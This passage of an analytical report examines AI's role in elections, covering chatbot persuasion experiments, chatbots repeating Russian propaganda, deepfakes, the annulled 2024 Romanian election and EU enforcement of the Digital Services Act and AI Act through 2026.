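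In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments comparing AI models with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

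Speed and length seem to explain the advantage. The AI wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to a human pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. This shows that chatbots can change what people do as well as what they say in surveys, although giving to a well-known charity is not the same as changing a vote.

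### From a paid conversation to a campaign

A campaign must first persuade people to talk to its chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck, because it is unclear how many people would choose a demanding political discussion with a machine in their own time. The British participants in the *Science* study continued for seven exchanges on average, although they could have stopped after two and still collected their fee, but they had already signed up for a paid study.

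If a campaign gets 2% of voters to talk with its chatbot, and each conversation moves support by three points on the scale, the average shift across the electorate is 0.06 points. After a month, perhaps a third of that remains. A campaign that reached undecided voters in a close race could do better, but its opponents could deploy chatbots too. Vargiu and Nai note that adverts shift vote choices by less than one percentage point. Comparing that figure with the chatbot effect needs care, because an advert can reach millions of people who never asked to see it, and a change in vote choice is a different measure from movement along a scale of support.

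The participants in the *Nature* study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). A covert chatbot might do better because its target is off guard, or worse because the target has no reason to reply. Disclosing AI authorship may not help much. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages moved people by 9.74 points on average, and telling readers that an AI was the author made no significant difference. This counts against Csernatoni's case for transparency, but a label on a deepfake serves a different purpose, because it tells viewers that the event may not have happened.

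*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested conversations in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's mistaken beliefs about economics, and found that it persuaded them less when they thought it was biased. A voter who knows that a party runs a chatbot may therefore be harder to persuade than other experiments suggest.

The bottleneck may also be easing. In their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. They add that hundreds of millions of people talk to general chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. This is evidence of use and potential reach, but it doesn't show that these conversations have changed an election result. It does make the reviews of 2024 a weaker guide to future elections, because those reviews dealt mainly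 with images, audio and video.

### Chatbots and Russian propaganda

If voters choose to consult chatbots, the accuracy of the answers matters. Csernatoni cites a 2024 test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard gave ten leading chatbots 57 prompts each, based on 19 false stories from a Russian disinformation network, and about a third of the answers repeated the false claims. Some prompts were neutral questions, while others assumed the story was true or asked the chatbot to write an article promoting it.

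The test shows that chatbots could repeat Russian propaganda when someone raised the subject. It does not show that a third of ordinary political answers contained it, because most people do not ask about obscure fabricated stories. Estimating the rate in everyday use would require a sample of the questions voters ask. Developers have also replaced the tested models since then.

Ordinary mistakes may well affect more voters than propaganda does. Kapoor and Narayanan say that chatbots often answered election questions incorrectly without anyone intending to deceive. A wrong answer about how to register could keep someone from voting. Late in the 2024 US campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions, while the AI search company Perplexity continued and said its product was highly accurate.

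### Trust

Csernatoni's prediction that voters will grow cynical is harder to test than her claims about fakes. Carr and Köhler cite a 2023 UNESCO poll in which majorities in all 16 countries were concerned about AI and disinformation. They also cite a US survey in which more than half of those familiar with ChatGPT said they would mistrust election information from it. Neither result shows that trust in elections has fallen, and doubting a chatbot's account of an election could be sensible.

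Many Slovaks were already distrustful before the famous fake appeared. Only 18% trusted their government before the 2023 vote, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation, according to surveys cited by De Nadal and Jančárik. Kőváry Sólymos reports that Smer and Republika had also campaigned on the danger of a rigged vote. Csernatoni argues that fakes create distrust, which then increases vulnerability. In Slovakia, existing distrust probably made the fake easier to believe, and politicians did much of the spreading. Fakes and distrust could reinforce each other, but a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two effects.

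The clearest evidence for her worry comes from people who dismissed real material as fake. An Indian candidate said that a recording of him criticising his own party was a deepfake, but independent fact-checkers found it authentic. After Biden withdrew from the 2024 presidential race, false claims spread that his televised address was a deepfake. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that liars gain from doubt about whether material is real. These cases show that the possibility of deepfakes can damage public debate even when nobody has made one, but they do not show how many voters believed the claims.

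## Platform power and EU law, 2025 to 2026

After the December 2024 article, Csernatoni wrote less about fakes and more about the companies that distribute them. She also began to doubt that the EU would enforce its own laws. In May 2025 she wrote in *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025) that enforcement of the DSA was "in limbo". By then the Commission had supervised the largest platforms for almost 21 months without fining any of them. However, Lacourt (2025) reports in *European Commission preliminarily findings* that five days before Csernatoni's paper came out, the Commission told TikTok that its advertisement repository, a public archive of the adverts on the platform, appeared to break the law. The finding was preliminary, so TikTok could contest it before the Commission made a decision.

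Csernatoni particularly criticized the Commission for withdrawing its proposed AI liability directive. The AI Act sets conditions for putting a system on the market, whereas the directive would have covered compensation after harm occurred. People who sue over harm caused by an AI system may have to prove exactly how the system caused it, which is very hard for an outsider. The directive would have eased that burden by letting courts presume part of the causal link. Critics thought it overlapped with existing liability laws and would create uncertainty. Csernatoni countered that without it, victims would have "risks without rights".

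The loss of the directive probably mattered little for elections. It might have made it easier for a candidate harmed by a deepfake to sue, but an electorate cannot claim damages for a distorted campaign. The directive would still have been a step towards the financial accountability Csernatoni had demanded in December 2024.

In the paper, Csernatoni mainly argues that deregulation gives up democratic oversight without fixing the problems that hold European AI back. She says these are a shortage of venture capital, a market divided along national lines, and dependence on foreign infrastructure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70% of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider has about 2%. She recommends more public investment and a European digital infrastructure known as EuroStack, in addition to regulation.

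Csernatoni's October 2025 commentary *Corporate Geopolitics* describes large platforms as "quasi-governance institutions". Like laws on speech, a platform's internal rules determine what its users can say and see, but those users did not elect its executives. She cites Elon Musk's takeover of X and Jeff Bezos's ownership of the Washington Post as examples of power over public debate. However, wealthy people owned newspapers long before the internet, and she gives no evidence of how either man has affected an election.

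Csernatoni wants to democratise technology by building "public legitimacy" into algorithms and infrastructure. She also proposes regular dialogue between governments and companies, and a wider range of suppliers. In her short commentary, she does not say who would exercise democratic control or over which decisions. This matters because elected politicians who set the ranking rules for political content would have an interest in the result. The DSA partly avoids this problem by letting companies choose their own measures, subject to audits and outside research, but this makes the companies answerable to regulators and experts more than to voters.

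### The Romanian presidential election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent sympathetic to Russia, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. Most polls had put him below 10%. On 4 December, the Romanian president declassified intelligence documents that described about 25,000 TikTok accounts promoting Georgescu, many of which had become active about two weeks before the vote. The documents also described paid influencers who posted under shared hashtags. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending.

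On 6 December the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the election, relying partly on these documents (Albert 2024, *TikTok and the Romanian elections*). The court had validated the first round four days earlier, and Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the runoff.

The authorities have not documented any significant role for AI-generated content. The court's ruling mentioned the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, but it did not identify a deepfake. The declassified documents mainly concern coordinated accounts, undisclosed payments and the exploitation of TikTok's recommendation algorithm. The algorithm is itself a form of AI, which may explain the court's wording, but it selects videos rather than making them. Even perfect watermarking of synthetic content would have done little about these tactics. The Romanian case therefore supports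 Csernatoni's 2024 claims about algorithms much better than her claims about fakes.

It remains disputed who ran the campaign and whether it changed the result. The documents compared its methods with Russian operations elsewhere but contained no public proof that Russia had directed it, and Moscow denied involvement. The Romanian investigative site Snoop then reported that the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. It was unclear whether someone had hijacked that campaign.

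Elena Lasconi, the liberal who would have faced Georgescu in the runoff, condemned the annulment, as did the US vice-president, JD Vance, who called the evidence flimsy. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that courts should not cancel elections based on classified intelligence alone. The court's defenders can reply that it also relied on undeclared funding, which would break electoral law whoever had paid, but proof of such a breach does not show that it decided the vote.

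In March 2025 the authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun. George Simion, a nationalist who had backed him, won the first round on 4 May with about 41%. Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, then beat Simion in the runoff with 53.6%. Georgescu and Simion had together taken about 37% in November 2024, so nationalist support persisted after the TikTok campaign ended. The campaign may have helped Georgescu overtake other nationalists more than it increased their total support. Anger at the annulment could also have increased the nationalist vote in May, so the comparison is inconclusive.

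The Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its election data on 5 December 2024 and opened formal proceedings on 17 December. It is investigating whether TikTok protected its recommendation system against coordinated manipulation, and how it handled political advertising. According to The Diplomat's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024), the Commission is also examining whether TikTok dealt with the regional and linguistic risks of a national election.

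The investigation was still open in October 2026. Hodea (2026), in *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*, reports that the Commission was asking TikTok for large amounts of evidence and looking for more in other European elections. TikTok says that in 2024 it removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians and, from late October, more than 5,500 election-related items under its misinformation rules. These figures confirm that people tried to manipulate the platform, but they don't measure how many voters the attempts reached.

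### Aggression, carelessness and drift

In *Assessing Information Ecosystems*, published in July 2026, Csernatoni and Alicia Wanless, who directs Carnegie's Information Environment Project, criticise the EU's habit of grouping everything from cut undersea cables to disinformation under the label "hybrid threats". They propose studying the whole information ecosystem, meaning the people, tools, institutions and content through which a community informs itself, together with the conditions that shape them. They distinguish three kinds of problem, which the last column of this table applies to Romania.

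| Problem | Remedy they propose | Possible Romanian example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate aggression: someone pursues a hostile goal | Sanctions, counterintelligence, deterrence, law enforcement | Suspected Russian direction of the accounts |
| Carelessness or greed: ordinary business choices leave the system weak | Rules, oversight, liability | A recommendation system that coordinated accounts could exploit |
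| Drift: many actors together produce a result that nobody controls | Monitoring, institutional change, resilience | Weak local news and low trust, which left rumours unchallenged |

They describe Romania as a "single feedback loop" in which platform design, commercial incentives, foreign-linked accounts and weak domestic media together produced a constitutional crisis. They also warn against "threat inflation", which means blaming foreign enemies for problems that are largely home-made, such as platforms that amplify outrage, concentrated media ownership and the decline of local journalism.

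This changes the emphasis of the 2024 article, which treated fakes as the source of the distrust. In the 2026 account, hostile actors exploit weaknesses that already exist, which fits the Slovak case better. Generative AI is also less central, as one of several technologies that make existing threats larger and faster. Some of the earlier alarm remains. The paper describes a hypothetical deepfake emergency alert that causes panic and physical damage, and it claims that Russia, China, the United States and others are exploiting "every weakness" in Europe's defences. It gives no evidence for the scope of that second claim, which fits poorly with its warning about threat inflation.

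The three categories are useful, but officials may not know which one they face. Nobody has settled who was behind the accounts in Romania, and a government cannot sensibly impose sanctions on an unknown culprit. Platform rules can still apply, because TikTok must resist coordinated manipulation whether a foreign state or a Romanian party paid for it. Drift is the hardest category to act on, since no one is responsible for it and the paper gives no way to measure it.

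Csernatoni and Wanless recommend that the EU:

- draw up a road map based on regular assessments of national information ecosystems and critical dependencies;
- agree in advance who leads the response to a threat, what triggers it and when to escalate;
- govern digital infrastructure as a democratic public good as well as an industrial asset;
- fund targeted measures where one failure is most likely to cause others.

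The second and most concrete recommendation is to set up temporary teams during election periods. These would combine specialists in platforms, cybersecurity, economic security and electoral integrity, and would review their own performance afterwards. In 2024 the Romanian documents reached Brussels only after the first round, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). A team already at work might have shared the evidence before anyone voted, if the intelligence services had recognised the problem in time and been willing to disclose it.

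They describe the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition law for large platforms) as the most direct European attempts to discipline the technology giants. But they leave open how effective these laws are and whether the EU will need more tools as AI agents develop.

### What the DSA has produced

The table below is based mainly on the European Commission's list of supervised services, as updated on 6 November 2026. It also includes later decisions on Meta.

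| Company | Outcome | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| X | Fined €120 million, December 2025 | Misleading verification ticks, advertisement repository, researchers' access to data |
| Temu | Fined €200 million, May 2026 | Online marketplace |
| AliExpress | Fined €550 million, July 2026 | Online marketplace |
| TikTok | No fine; commitments accepted; several preliminary findings | Advertising archive, data access, addictive design, minors, recommendations |
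| Meta | No fine; several preliminary findings; one case settled by a pledge | Reporting tools, scam adverts and other matters |

"In limbo" would therefore be too harsh now. But none of the three fines was for failing to manage election risks, and the two largest were against shopping sites. The X decision is the most relevant to elections, because fake accounts can exploit a misleading tick and outsiders need data to detect manipulation. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X's recommendation system and its chatbot, Grok.

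The TikTok finding of 6 November 2026 may prove more important for Csernatoni's argument. The Commission said that the "For You" feed could draw users into "rabbit holes" of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The finding concerns mental health, but *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) notes that it rests on Articles 34 and 35, which also cover elections. If the finding stands, the Commission will have more authority to demand changes to how platforms rank political videos. TikTok calls the finding "fundamentally inaccurate", according to *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*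 (Euronews, 2026).

A case against Meta shows that the DSA can also reach deepfakes. On 3 December 2026 the Commission found, again provisionally, that Meta had failed to protect users from scam adverts. Some used AI-made impersonations of public figures to recommend investments, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission suggested that Meta verify its advertisers, which would also make it harder to run political deepfakes as paid adverts. A few days earlier Meta had avoided a fine in a separate case by promising to make illegal posts easier to report, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026).

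The Digital Services Act only partly covers standalone chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, based on its 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI must start complying by January 2027 with duties that include assessing risks to elections, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT is the only standalone chatbot on the November list.

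Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation clearly covers ChatGPT's search function, but that it is unclear whether it covers ordinary conversation. They think OpenAI may have to assess conversation as a "related system". This matters because the persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026 tested conversation, not search. Outside researchers will also gain a right to request data from OpenAI, which could help show how often voters discuss politics with ChatGPT and how accurate its answers are.

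### Later dates, a labelling code and the Democracy Shield

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify EU digital law. The package delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those intended to influence votes, from August 2026 to December 2027, too late for France's presidential election in the spring of 2027. Csernatoni's warning about a retreat from regulation has so far proved more accurate for systems intended to influence votes than for the marking of AI content, where the only delay was four extra months for systems already on the market.

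A voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies meet the marking and labelling duties. Its first draft, from December 2025, called for providers to combine several kinds of mark, such as metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is reliable enough. It also proposed a common icon for deepfakes. Companies that do not sign must still obey the law and find their own way to show that they do.

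The European Democracy Shield, which the Commission presented in November 2025, is a policy plan rather than a law. It includes support for fact-checkers and independent media, and a European Centre for Democratic Resilience where EU institutions and member states can share information. It also promises a DSA protocol for responding to serious incidents. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* notes that part of the work involves the signatories of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation. That code is voluntary, and X left its predecessor in 2023.

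Csernatoni and Wanless count the Shield among the EU's attempts to connect separate policies, but they consider much of the existing coordination "rhetorical" and ineffective. The incident protocol could address part of this criticism if it specifies who acts first and on what evidence. The Shield also covers media literacy and civic participation, which they say the EU has underfunded and treated as peripheral to security.

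### Objections to the EU's approach

Vance and other US officials argue that European rules restrict free speech. In December 2025 Washington barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the DSA, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States. Supporters of the law reply that it does not ban disinformation and requires platforms to consider freedom of expression. The fine on X concerned design and transparency, not opinions, and the Romanian annulment was a national court's decision, not an application of the DSA. These are good answers to the charge of direct censorship, but a company facing a heavy fine may still delete lawful posts to be safe. The term "civic discourse" is broad enough to make this a reasonable concern.

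Others say that regulation holds back innovation. Csernatoni cites figures from a report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, showing that AI companies in the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the United States. She replies that the United States and China lead because of state-backed investment and computing power, not looser rules, and that the AI Act leaves most systems without heavy obligations. Her comparison cannot separate the effect of money from that of rules. She also concedes that Europe's reputation for strictness deters founders and investors "whether justified or not", so some of the harm to innovation may be real even if the rules are lighter than people think. The objection is weaker for elections, because the DSA's strictest duties apply only to very large services. The AI Act's marking duty also applies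 to much smaller companies, so its effect on them deserves more attention.

The third objection is that the EU enforces its rules too slowly and too weakly. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) reports that two Romanian members of the European Parliament, Vlad Voiculescu and Dan Barna, called the Commission's slowness over TikTok "a danger to democracy". Barna wanted rapid responses instead of findings after the event. DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA’s Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) attributes the delays partly to the law's complexity and partly to geopolitics.

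Hodea reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, says the Commission must examine allegations before it acts and does not want to influence who wins. A decision that fails in court would help nobody, and companies sometimes change their practices without a fine. But Romania elected a new president in May 2025, and the Commission has yet to say whether TikTok broke the law in the election that the court annulled. Faster intervention would increase the free-speech risk, because a regulator that orders changes to a feed during a campaign may affect the result. The Commission could reduce that risk by testing platforms' safeguards before campaigns begin and publishing what it finds.
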